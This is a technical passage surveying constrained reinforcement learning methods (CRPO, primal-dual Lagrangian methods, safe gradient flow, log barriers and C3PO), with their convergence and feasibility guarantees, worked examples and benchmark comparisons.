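The proof tracks how far the current policy is from the best feasible one, $\pi^\star$, using the KL divergence averaged over the states that $\pi^\star$ visits. When the current policy exceeds a limit by more than $\eta$, its cost is at least $\eta$ higher than that of $\pi^\star$. A natural gradient step on that cost then reduces the divergence by at least $\alpha\eta$, up to small errors. The divergence starts at a finite value and can't be negative, so the method can't keep repairing violations indefinitely. Either at least half of the policies enter the list, or the policies on the list have an average reward at least as high as that of $\pi^\star$. The argument doesn't require a feasible start or Slater's condition, so it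 also covers a limit of zero, although the tolerance still permits some cost.

The proof establishes a stronger safety guarantee than the theorem states. Every policy on the list had an estimated cost of at most $d_i+\eta$, so its true cost is at most that plus the estimation error. Because this bound applies to each listed policy, a large violation by one can't be offset by low costs in the others. The random choice matters only for the reward, and a designer could instead pick the listed policy with the highest estimated reward. The final policy of the run may not be on the list, in which case the bound doesn't apply to it.

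The switching rule works on the driver with a single $p$ if training starts in the right place. With ordinary gradients, a tolerance of 0.01 and steps of 0.01, $p$ falls from 1 toward the limit and then stays between about 0.875 and 0.902. Every policy on that run's list has a cost of at most 0.21. A run that starts at $p=0.30$ still ends at $p=0$, but its list is empty, so the algorithm has nothing to return and the failure is obvious.

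For tabular problems, the guarantee can require very long training. With the constants in the appendix, guaranteeing a tolerance of 1 takes about 110 billion updates for a problem with 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step and a uniform initial policy. Each update also needs a number of evaluation steps that grows roughly in proportion to $T$. These are worst-case figures, and the method may do much better.

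Xu and colleagues tested their method by training neural networks on two standard control tasks, each with two constraints, with the tolerance set to 0.5. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole without entering certain zones or letting the pole tilt by more than six degrees. With their method, the constraint values, averaged over ten runs, stayed almost exactly at their limits. A multiplier method with a tuned step size also met the limits eventually, but it was less stable and earned less reward.

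### Violations that cancel

Ding and colleagues combine natural gradient steps on the Lagrangian with the usual capped multiplier. Suppose rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, and Slater's condition holds with a margin of $\xi$. For tabular softmax policies and exact gradients, they prove that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_R(\pi^\star)-J_R(\pi_t)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},$$

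$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)\Big\}\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first falls to 1 after about five billion updates. For ordinary gradients, the bound shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$ and depends on how well the starting distribution covers the states. It also requires an initial policy that earns at least the best feasible reward.

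In the second bound, the maximum with zero is outside the sum, so policies with cost below the limit can offset policies that exceed it. Each update adds $\eta_\lambda(J_C(\pi_t)-d)$ to the multiplier, where $\eta_\lambda$ is its step size. If the multiplier starts at zero and never reaches its upper bound, the differences $J_C(\pi_t)-d$ sum to at most $\lambda_T/\eta_\lambda$. The average violation is therefore at most $\lambda_T/(\eta_\lambda T)$, which is small even if some individual policies far exceed the limit.

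In the earlier problem, action A has a reward and a cost of 1, action B has a reward and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.5. With the step sizes that Ding and colleagues prescribe for $T=10{,}000$, the policy picks A almost every time for about 200 updates, then B for about 200, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over the run exceeds the limit by at most about 0.01, but about half of the policies have a cost close to 1, about twice the limit.

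Ding and colleagues also show that training against a slightly stricter limit can reduce the average violation to exactly zero, but this doesn't stop the policy from swinging between actions. In the example, a limit of 0.49 would change how long the policy spends on each action, but the policies that pick A would still have a cost of about 1.

A stricter measure is the strong violation, which counts only the excesses:

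$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max\{0,\ J_C(\pi_t)-d\}.$$

In the A and B example, it averages about 0.25 per update. Müller and colleagues note in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that methods based on linear programs already had bounds without cancellation, but multiplier methods lacked them because their policies oscillate. In the group's later simulations, reported in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), ordinary multiplier methods could accumulate errors in proportion to the number of episodes when cancellation was not allowed. Versions with regularization, an added term that damps the oscillations, did not.

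If the strong violation is small, most policies from a long run are nearly feasible. The final policy can still violate the constraints by a large amount, because one large excess hardly changes the total.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, damp the oscillations by changing the gradient. If $g_k$ is the current gradient and $g_{k-1}$ the previous one, their method follows

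$$2g_k-g_{k-1}=g_k+(g_k-g_{k-1}),$$

which anticipates the next gradient by assuming that the latest change will continue. Both the policy and the multiplier must use this correction, because correcting only one of them can leave the pair circling. They prove that the last iterate converges to an optimal feasible solution when the algorithm updates occupancy measures directly. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and they acknowledge that they lack a theory for that case.

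Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its body below a certain height. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but individual runs alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. With the correction, the walker learned to move on its knees. They also found that an existing benchmark used extreme limits that avoided oscillations, so good results on it are weak evidence of a stable final policy.

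Regularization is the other main approach. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* uses it for known environments, adding the policy's entropy and a quadratic term in the multiplier. The multiplier update becomes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ (1-\eta_\lambda\tau)\lambda+\eta_\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)\},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the regularization. The multiplier now leaks a little at each step, so old violations lose their influence.

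If the multiplier settles at a positive value, the leak makes the final policy exceed the limit by $J_C(\pi)-d=\tau\lambda$. In the example with actions A and B, training settles at a cost of about 0.596 for $\tau=0.1$ and 0.51 for $\tau=0.01$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the violation but also weakens the damping. Designers can compensate with a stricter limit if some policy satisfies it. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) uses only the entropy term and solves for the policy almost completely before each multiplier update. Its method returns a single policy whose shortfall and violation are both of order $1/T$ after roughly $T$ iterations.

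When the environment is unknown, the agent also has to explore. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses optimistic estimates, which overstate the value of actions with little data so that the agent tries them. This removes the need to start episodes in every state, but the agent has to try some actions before it knows whether they are safe.

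For tabular problems, the method in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes to reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. Tran and colleagues reduce this to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 then takes a million episodes instead of a hundred trillion.

The result also covers large problems with a suitable structure, such as rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. It requires Slater's condition and a log-linear policy, which applies a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. The policy's features must also reproduce the differences in estimated value between actions, with only a small error in every state, not just on average over the states the agent usually visits. In an experiment on a synthetic problem with this structure, the regularized method oscillated less than the ordinary one.

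Montenegro and colleagues (2024) prove last-iterate convergence for more general policies. According to Tran and colleagues, this result assumes that the policy's own gradient estimates lead to global progress, and doesn't address exploration. The driver with a single $p$ doesn't satisfy that assumption.

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go further and assume that the Lagrangian, written as a function to minimize, is strongly convex in the policy's parameters. They say this is generally false in reinforcement learning but suggest that it may hold near a local minimum. The assumption fails at the driver's optimum, where the Lagrangian curves downward.

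### How wide a network must be

Xu and colleagues extend their proof to a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, in which training changes only the first layer of weights. These weights must stay within a fixed distance of their random initial values. In a very wide network, each weight then changes so little that the output is almost linear in the weights, so much of the tabular argument still applies.

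The theorem also assumes that an infinitely wide network of this kind can represent the value function of every policy, and that the features of the state-action pairs the agent encounters are not concentrated near any plane through the origin. Other assumptions limit the noise in the estimates. Xu and colleagues note that the proof works without them but gives a weaker bound.

Even after unlimited training, the guaranteed reward and cost keep an error of order

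$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $m=128$, the expression is about 54,000, far above the highest possible discounted cost of 100. Ignoring constants, it falls to 1 at a width of $10^{40}$. A wider network also needs more updates, because the tolerance in the theorem includes a term of order $m/\sqrt T$.

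No practical network comes close to that width. The networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments had two hidden layers of 128 units each, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Practitioners also usually train every layer, and the weights can move far enough for the network to learn new features, which the proof excludes. The good results on the two control tasks therefore support the switching rule but don't confirm the theorem's explanation of why it works.

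Ding and colleagues allow more general policies, including neural networks, but their result includes an error that further training doesn't remove. The error depends on how well a single change in the parameters can reproduce the advantages in all the relevant states. In the driver example, holding back the second time lowers the cost by 1 if the driver held back the first time, but raises it by 0.5 if the driver pulled out. Changing the single $p$ can only change both probabilities together. A network has the same difficulty when it represents two states similarly but they call for different actions.

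The list of policies kept in *CRPO* is useful even for a network of ordinary size. *CRPO* uses the width assumptions to prove that the list won't be empty and that its policies earn a high reward. A listed policy's safety depends only on the accuracy of its cost estimate. Selecting from thousands of noisy estimates favors policies whose costs were underestimated, so a designer should test the chosen policy again on fresh runs before deploying it.

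## Methods that keep every policy feasible during training

The switching method in *CRPO* returns a policy that passed a cost check, but during training the agent also runs policies that failed it. When a robot learns outside a simulator, every policy it runs must meet the cost limit, including those nobody will deploy. Constrained Policy Optimization bounds the cost after each update, but that bound can exceed the limit by more than the largest possible cost. Two other families of methods aim to keep every policy within the limit, but they need a feasible policy to start from. They also guarantee feasibility only with high probability, because they estimate costs from sample runs.

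### The safe gradient flow

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want an algorithm that one can stop at any moment and still get a safe policy. They start from the safe gradient flow, a differential equation whose solutions stay in the feasible set if they begin there, and turn it into a sequence of updates. With $g(\theta)=J_C(\theta)-d$, the next policy is the $y$ that solves

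$$\max_y\ \nabla J_R(\theta)^\top(y-\theta)-\frac{1}{2h}\|y-\theta\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \alpha h\,g(\theta)+\nabla g(\theta)^\top(y-\theta)+\frac{1}{2h}\|y-\theta\|^2\le0,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\alpha>0$ sets how fast the policy may approach the limit. Jia and Grimmer's update has a similar quadratic margin, but this one uses only the value and slope of the cost at the current policy, and with one constraint it has a closed-form solution.

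To see why the next policy is feasible, suppose the gradient of $g$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. Then $g(y)$ exceeds its linear approximation by at most $\frac L2\|y-\theta\|^2$, and substituting the constraint gives

$$g(y)\ \le\ (1-\alpha h)\,g(\theta)-\frac12\Big(\frac1h-L\Big)\|y-\theta\|^2.$$

If $\theta$ is feasible and $h$ is below both $1/\alpha$ and $1/L$, neither term on the right is positive, so $y$ is feasible too. The update also leaves at least a fraction $1-\alpha h$ of the slack, which is the distance between the cost and its limit. This argument doesn't use a constraint qualification.

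In the running example $L=3$, so $h=0.25$ and $\alpha=3$ are allowed. Starting at $p=1$, the driver moves to 0.930, 0.903 and 0.894, with costs of 0.133, 0.181 and 0.195, and approaches the optimum from the safe side. At $p=0.30$ there is no update, because no $y$ satisfies the constraint. Leaving aside bounds on the parameters, a solution exists only if

$$\|\nabla g(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ 2\alpha\,g(\theta),$$

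and near the peak of the cost the left side is almost zero. The method therefore can't carry a run to the trap at $p=0$, but it can't rescue one either.

### How many episodes a safe update takes

The algorithm has to estimate $g$ and the two gradients from $N$ episodes. If the estimates of the cost and of its gradient are each off by at most $\epsilon$, the bound above grows by $\epsilon\,(1+\|y-\theta\|)$. The next policy is still feasible as long as $\epsilon$ is at most

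$$M=\frac{(1-\alpha h)\,|\hat g(\theta)|+\frac12\big(\frac1h-L\big)\|y-\theta\|^2}{1+\|y-\theta\|},$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimate and the current policy appears feasible. Proposition 5 converts this into a number of episodes. For the cost estimate, the requirement is about

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{M^2},$$

where $\sigma$ bounds how far an episode's total cost can be from the limit. The gradient estimate needs a similar condition, which becomes stricter as the number of parameters grows. If both hold, the next policy is feasible with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

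For the driver, with $\sigma=1$ and a failure probability of 0.001, the cost estimate alone needs the following numbers of episodes.

| Current $p$ | Slack | Episodes for the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6,900 |
| 0.930 | 0.067 | 59,000 |
| 0.903 | 0.019 | 710,000 |
| 0.894 | 0.005 | 10 million |

The number of episodes needed grows roughly as one over the square of the slack. Because $M$ depends on the estimates, Mestres and colleagues suggest collecting episodes until $N$ is large enough. At an optimum on the boundary, the slack, the step and $M$ are all zero, so this process never ends, although they argue that it always does. Each further check of the data also adds another chance of being misled, so a strict guarantee would have to divide $\delta$ among the checks.

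The constant $L$ is harder to supply than the episodes. A later paper by Mestres and colleagues gives a formula for it, based on the discount factor, the episode length and the smoothness of the policy. For the paper's navigation task, the formula gives a value above 200,000, so only step sizes below 0.000005 are certain to be safe. The experiment used 0.1, which the theorem covers only if the true constant is below 10. The true constant may well be that small, since the formula gives a worst-case value, but the paper doesn't show that it is.

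### A thousand updates

If each update has a failure probability of 0.001, the probabilities add up to 1 over 1,000 updates, which gives no useful guarantee for the whole run. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one infeasible policy would be $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

In the later paper, Mestres and colleagues add up the failure probabilities explicitly. With $q$ constraints and $H$ updates, every policy in the run is feasible with probability at least $1-2qH\delta$, whether or not the failures are independent. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates with one constraint, each update may fail with a probability of at most 0.00001. Lowering that probability from 0.001 to 0.00001 takes only about 56% more episodes per update, because $N$ depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. In a run with no fixed end, the failure probabilities must shrink fast enough to have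 a small sum, for example in proportion to $1/k^2$ at update $k$.

### Safe but frozen

Unlike the feasibility argument, the convergence argument needs a constraint qualification. When the limit is zero and the gradient of the cost vanishes at every feasible policy, this update leaves the vacuum cleaner in its dock, as Jia and Grimmer's does, even though staying there isn't a KKT point if the vacuum cleaner could earn more reward by moving. This is a counterexample to Lemma 1 of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which, as printed, states without a constraint qualification that the update leaves a feasible policy unchanged exactly when that policy is a KKT point.

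The later paper separates the two claims. Its robust safe gradient flow moves the policy in a direction $\xi$ that satisfies

$$\alpha\,g_j(\theta)+\nabla g_j(\theta)^\top\xi+\frac{\beta(\theta)}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le0\quad\text{for every constraint } j,$$

where $\beta(\theta)>0$ adds the margin for errors. At an equilibrium $\xi=0$, so the condition reduces to $\alpha g_j(\theta)\le0$. Every equilibrium is therefore feasible, with or without a constraint qualification. If MFCQ holds there, the equilibria are exactly the KKT points. Stationary points of the Lagrangian have no such property.

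Convergence with estimated gradients needs more. In the earlier paper, Mestres and colleagues assume that

$$\|\nabla g(\theta)\|^2-2\alpha\,g(\theta)$$

stays above some positive constant throughout the run. At a feasible policy this expression is zero only if the constraint is tight and its gradient vanishes, so the assumption is a quantitative form of MFCQ. They also assume that every policy in the run appears feasible. With enough updates and episodes, at least one policy in the run is then so close to a KKT point that an exact update would barely move it. It need not be the last one, and finding it takes further estimation.

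The later paper proves that the policies approach the set of KKT points with probability 1. It assumes that MFCQ and a second regularity condition hold at every feasible policy, and that the update problem can be solved at every infeasible one. The step sizes and estimation errors must also shrink to zero. In practice, shrinking the errors means running more and more episodes per update. The algorithm adds the constraint $\|\theta\|^2\le C$ to keep the parameters bounded. If a run ends on the surface of this ball, the final policy is still feasible for the original problem but may be a KKT point only of the problem with the added constraint.

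### Starting slightly over the limit

Finding a safe initial policy can be difficult. For a simulated robot that can move in any direction, Mestres and colleagues built one by hand, with actions that point away from the obstacles. For a wheeled robot, the only safe policy they had was to stand still, so they started from random parameters, which usually gave an unsafe policy.

The theory covers some infeasible starting policies. When $g(\theta)>0$, the first term in the bound on $g(y)$ is positive, so the bound guarantees a feasible next policy only if the step is long enough for the second term to outweigh the first. The later paper proves recovery in a single update, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ per constraint, under exactly this condition. Mestres and colleagues describe the condition as covering violations that are "not too extreme".

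But a small violation isn't enough, because the steps near a KKT point are short. From $p=0.80$, where the cost is 0.14 over the limit, exact updates with the same $h$ and $\alpha$ reduce the excess to 0.009 and then 0.002. The excess keeps shrinking by about three quarters per update but never reaches zero, because the reward is higher at smaller $p$ and each update therefore raises $p$ only as far as its constraint requires. Training against a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.19, would bring the cost below 0.2 after finitely many updates.

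### Robots among obstacles

Mestres and colleagues tested the original method on a square area with five obstacles, in episodes of about 50 steps. The policy for the robot that can move in any direction had 800 parameters, and training took 1,500 updates with 100 episodes each. The policy for the wheeled robot had 8,000 parameters, and training took 4,000 updates with 200 episodes each. The results are averages over five runs, with the reward taken from the last 100 updates.

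| Method | Reward, any direction | Safe policies | Reward, wheeled | Safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| Safe gradient flow | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

For the first robot, 99.96% means about three unsafe policies out of 7,500, compared with nine for CPO. That difference is too small to show that either method is safer, and the clearer gain is in the wheeled robot's reward. The percentages are also based on each policy's estimated cost, not its true cost.

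The theorem doesn't explain these results, because it requires far more data than the experiment used. For a short update of the first robot and a failure probability of 0.001, it would require about 600,000 episodes for the cost estimate alone, and the experiment used 100. Even with ten episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe, and with 400 none were. The authors take this as a sign that their bounds may be conservative for this task. The constraint was also loose. Meeting it guarantees only a probability above 50% that the first robot avoids every obstacle during an episode. For the wheeled robot, the corresponding formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing.

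The later paper's algorithm also reuses episodes from earlier policies, weighting each by how much more likely its actions are under the current policy. The general bound on the error from these reused episodes contains the factor $1/\nu^{T+1}$, where $\nu$ is the lowest probability density of any action and $T$ is the time horizon. In the navigation task, actions range over an area of 100, so $\nu$ is at most 0.01 and the factor is at least $10^{102}$. A second bound is much tighter when the old and new policies are close.

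Mestres and colleagues tested the method on navigation and on a cart that balances a pole without hitting a wall. Training on the cart task ran for 300 rounds, each with 30 episodes and two updates. Averaged over five runs, the method stayed within the limit and earned more reward than CPO. In the navigation task, reusing episodes helped only when they clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping biases the estimates, and the theorem requires unbiased ones, so its guarantee doesn't cover the version that performed best.

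### A barrier at the limit

A log barrier keeps the policy away from the limit by changing the objective. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, write the slack of each constraint as $u_i(\theta)=d_i-J_{C_i}(\theta)$ and maximize

$$B_\eta(\theta)=J_R(\theta)+\eta\sum_i\log u_i(\theta),$$

where $\eta>0$ is the strength of the barrier. Since the derivative of $\log u$ is $1/u$, the gradient is

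$$\nabla B_\eta(\theta)=\nabla J_R(\theta)-\sum_i\frac{\eta}{u_i(\theta)}\,\nabla J_{C_i}(\theta).$$

The factor $\lambda_i=\eta/u_i$ acts as a multiplier without a separate update rule. With $\eta=0.01$, it is 0.1 at a slack of 0.1, 1 at a slack of 0.01 and 10 at a slack of 0.001. Where the gradient is zero, the policy satisfies the KKT conditions except that $\lambda_iu_i=\eta$ instead of zero. In the running example, training converges to $p\approx0.901$, with a cost of 0.183 and a reward of 0.099. The best feasible reward is 0.109, and the difference goes to zero as $\eta$ does.

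A barrier doesn't stop a long step from jumping over it, so the step size has to shrink near the limit. Let $b$ be the slope of the slack in the direction of the step and $M$ a bound on how fast the gradient of the cost changes. A step of length $r$ reduces the slack by at most $|b|r+\frac M2r^2$. If

$$r\ \le\ \frac{u}{\sqrt{Mu}+2|b|},$$

this reduction is at most $u/2$, so no update uses up more than half of the slack. Starting at $p=1$ with a slack of 0.2, the driver may move by 0.042, which leaves 0.119. The algorithm replaces $u$ with a lower confidence bound and $|b|$ with an upper one. It also limits the step according to the curvature of the barrier, which grows like $1/u^2$.

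### Keeping away from the boundary

Repeatedly halving the slack would never break the limit, but the steps would become tiny and the estimates would need an extremely large number of samples. To rule this out, Ni and Kamgarpour assume an extended version of MFCQ, which requires that every feasible policy have a direction that reduces all the nearly tight costs at a rate of at least $\ell>0$. When the slack is small enough, the barrier terms then dominate the gradient, and the next update increases the product of the small slacks. The slack therefore never falls below $c\,\eta$, where the constant $c$ depends on the problem. Ordinary MFCQ implies the extended version if the policies at the limit form a closed and bounded set.

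This floor determines the number of samples. An error $\epsilon$ in an estimated cost changes the barrier's gradient by about $\eta\epsilon/u^2$, which is of order $\epsilon/\eta$ when the slack $u$ is of order $\eta$. To keep the change below $\eta$, the error must be of order $\eta^2$, which takes order $1/\eta^4$ episodes per update. With $\eta=\varepsilon$, reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, and therefore order $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples in total, up to logarithms. With $m$ constraints and $T$ updates, every policy is feasible with probability at least $1-mT\delta$.

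Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with methods that permit violations during training. Among those with similar assumptions, a primal-dual method by Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal needs the fewest samples.

| Method | Samples | Guarantee on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Average violation of zero |
| Ding and colleagues, general policies | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Average violation of order $\varepsilon$ |
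| Log barrier | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Every policy feasible, with high probability |

Ignoring constants, the log barrier method needs 10,000 times as many samples as Bai and colleagues' method to reach an accuracy of 0.01, but it doesn't need a simulator that can start runs in any state.

The constants matter here too, because

$$c=\Big(\frac{\ell}{4L\,(1+4m/3)}\Big)^m,$$

where $L$ now bounds the length of the gradients, and the number of episodes per update grows as $1/c^4$. With slopes like the driver's, adding a second constraint multiplies that number by nearly 600,000.

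The $\varepsilon^{-6}$ result also guarantees a nearly optimal policy under two further assumptions. The first is that the policy class can represent the advantages of actions well. The second, called Fisher non-degeneracy, is that every change in the parameters noticeably changes the action probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax networks violate the second assumption as they become deterministic. The policies stay feasible without either assumption, but training could then stop early at a poor policy.

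The experiment used a small six-by-six grid with two forbidden areas, four actions and a discount factor of 0.7. Ni and Kamgarpour report that the policies stayed feasible and converged to the optimum. An earlier barrier method with a fixed step size needed manual tuning to stay safe.

### The barrier without the constraint qualification

If the extended MFCQ fails, the policies remain feasible but training can become impractically slow. With accurate enough estimates, the barrier objective never decreases during training. Since the reward is bounded, $\eta\log u_i$ can't fall below some fixed value, so the slack stays positive and is at least of order $e^{-1/\eta}$, ignoring the discount factor. With slack this small, the theorem requires order $e^{4/\eta}$ episodes per update and $e^{2/\eta}$ updates. For $\eta=0.1$, that is about $2\times10^{17}$ episodes for each of 500 million updates.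 The theorem's optimality guarantee also weakens, because the error from a limited policy class grows by a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\eta=0.1$.

Ni and Kamgarpour illustrate the slowdown with the problem of minimizing $y$ subject to

$$y^3+x\ge0,\qquad y^3-2x\ge0.$$

The feasible region narrows to a point at the solution, $x=y=0$, where the two constraint gradients point in opposite directions. The barrier's optimum is at $y=6\eta$, where the smaller slack is $162\,\eta^3$. For $\eta=0.01$, $y$ is 0.06 and the slack is 0.00016. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.001 brings $y$ ten times closer to the solution but makes the slack 1,000 times smaller. The required number of episodes grows as one over the fourth power of the slack, so it rises by a factor of $10^{12}$, compared with $10^4$ when the qualification holds.

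With nonnegative costs and a limit of zero, the barrier method can't start, because every feasible policy has a slack of exactly zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

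## Local optima that satisfy the constraint

A policy can stay within its limit throughout training and still end up with far less reward than the best feasible policy. In the example of the driver behind the cyclist, raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.55 makes two separate ranges of $p$ feasible, from 0 to 0.054 and from 0.612 to 1. The best policy is $p=0$, which earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 0.5. Training that starts from the cautious policy $p=1$ and takes small feasible steps ends at $p\approx0.612$, with a reward of 0.388.

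That policy is a KKT point with a multiplier of about 1.2. The multiplier correctly predicts that loosening the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.012 to the reward, but it gives no information about the other feasible range. Second derivatives wouldn't help either, because the policy is a local maximum. If every policy below $p=0.1$ had a cost above 0.55, then $p\approx0.612$ would be the best feasible policy, and every measurement near it would be unchanged.

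A disappointing reward also matters for safety, because designers are then tempted to loosen the limit. The table shows where training from $p=1$ ends as the limit loosens.

| Limit | Final $p$ | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.612 | 0.388 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.439 | 0.561 | 0.65 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

At first, each loosening of the limit raises the reward slightly and makes the car more dangerous. Training reaches $p=0$ only once the limit exceeds 0.667, the peak of the cost curve, even though $p=0$ also satisfies the original limit.

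### The best policy uses the whole budget

Fan and colleagues start from the idea that a policy whose cost is well below the limit may be wasting part of its budget. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns finite problems in which the designer may choose any policy. If no policy with the highest unconstrained reward is feasible, then every best feasible policy has a cost equal to the limit. To prove this, suppose a best feasible policy had a cost below the limit. Mixing a small enough share of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy measure into its own would raise the reward and keep the cost within the limit, so the policy could not have been the best.

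A policy that uses the whole budget isn't necessarily optimal. With the limit at 0.55, both $p\approx0.054$ and $p\approx0.612$ use the whole budget, but their rewards are 0.946 and 0.388. The best policy, $p=0$, doesn't use it all. The theorem doesn't apply here because the unconstrained optimum is feasible. Fan and colleagues extend the result to a network only if the network can match the best feasible reward of any policy. They don't claim that a more limited network's best policy must use the whole budget.

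Unused budget does have a local value when the reward and cost gradients point in broadly the same direction. Spending a fraction $\beta$ of the slack $|g(\theta)|$ then raises the reward by about

$$\beta\,|g(\theta)|\,\frac{\nabla J_R^\top\nabla J_C}{\|\nabla J_C\|^2}.$$

For example, under the original limit of 0.2, the driver at $p=0.95$ has a slack of 0.104 and could gain 0.028 by using half of it.

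### Along the boundary and toward it

The boundary-seeking update has two parts:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha_k\left[\nabla J_R-\frac{\nabla J_R^\top\nabla J_C}{\|\nabla J_C\|^2}\nabla J_C\;-\;\eta\,g(\theta_k)\,\frac{\nabla J_C}{\|\nabla J_C\|+\varepsilon}\right].$$

The first two terms form the tangential part, the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed. It raises the reward and, to first order, leaves the cost unchanged. The last term is the normal part, which lowers the cost of a policy over the limit and raises the cost of a policy under it. The setting $\eta$ controls its strength, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

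For exact gradients, Theorem 6.1 states that the cost converges to the limit. The assumptions are that the whole run stays in a closed and bounded set where the gradients are smooth, that the step sizes shrink at the usual rates, and that the cost gradient is at least $\mu>0$ in length throughout that set. If $G$ bounds the gradients from above, each update satisfies

$$\tfrac12 g(\theta_{k+1})^2\ \le\ \tfrac12 g(\theta_k)^2-\frac{\eta\mu^2}{G+\varepsilon}\,\alpha_k\,g(\theta_k)^2+C\alpha_k^2$$

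for some constant $C$. The middle term is what drives the violation to zero, and it disappears if $\mu=0$. Since the cost gradient vanishes at every infeasible stationary point, the assumption removes all such points from the region where training takes place. In the original example, with $p$ a logistic function of $\theta$, the run from $p=0.30$ fails the assumption, as it must, since its cost stays near 0.5.

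The assumption also excludes some of the safest policies, because the gradient of a nonnegative cost is zero wherever the cost is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a vacuum cleaner that starts in its dock, or to any problem with a cost limit of zero.

Even when the theorem applies, the cost can approach the limit from above. The accompanying rate bounds the average squared distance from the limit after $T$ updates by a constant over $\sqrt T$, so making the typical distance ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many updates.

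The driver has only one parameter, so the tangential part is zero and the reward has no influence on training. With the limit at 0.55, the normal part moves the driver from $p=1$ to the same poor policy as before. Starting from the best policy, $p=0$, it raises the cost to 0.55 and lowers the reward to 0.946. The multiplier at that endpoint is negative, so it is not a KKT point.

They also don't claim convergence to the best reward for a general network, and they give no convergence or sample-size guarantee for the algorithm they run. That algorithm rescales the gradients and estimates the distance from the limit with a formula they call a heuristic.

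Fan and colleagues compared their method with *CRPO* and one other method on a single Safety Gymnasium task, in which a simulated robot must reach goals without entering hazards. They published the results as learning curves, without a table of values. Their method earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two methods' costs settled well below it. This fits the idea that a policy can earn more reward by using the slack under the cost limit, but one task with two competing methods is weak evidence, and Fan and colleagues say it doesn't establish a general ranking.

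### Reaching the limit too early

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) argue in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that the constraint boundary is curved for neural policies, and that a training run that reaches it early is more likely to settle in a poor local optimum that satisfies the constraint. They recommend following the central path instead, which is the curve of solutions that a barrier method traces as its barrier weakens.

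Their method, C3PO, adds a penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. If $b=d-J_C(\theta_k)$ is the current slack and $\Delta_C$ the predicted rise in cost, the penalty is

$$\kappa\,\max\{0,\ \Delta_C-\min(b,\,wb)\}.$$

With $w=0.05$, each update can use up to 5% of the remaining slack without a penalty. If the predictions were exact and no update used more than that, at least about half the slack would remain after 14 updates. Setting $w=1$ gives an earlier method, P3O, which penalizes an update only when it is predicted to violate the constraint.

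Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in a single update that can choose any policy, a large enough penalty gives the same solution as a hard constraint. They don't prove that the whole run avoids poor optima, and they leave theoretical guarantees to future work. Taking small steps toward the boundary wouldn't help the driver with a limit of 0.55. Starting from $p=1$, the driver would still end at 0.612, because every route to $p=0$ passes through policies that exceed the limit.

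The method was tested on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, training for ten million steps with five random seeds. The table gives the final reward on five of the tasks, with the cost in parentheses. PPO-Lag is a multiplier method built on PPO.

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5389 (1.2) | 5746 (12.2) | 5569 (16.2) | 5814 (12.7) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 29.8 (23.1) | 30.9 (31.7) |
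| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.7 (28.9) | 0.6 (18.2) |
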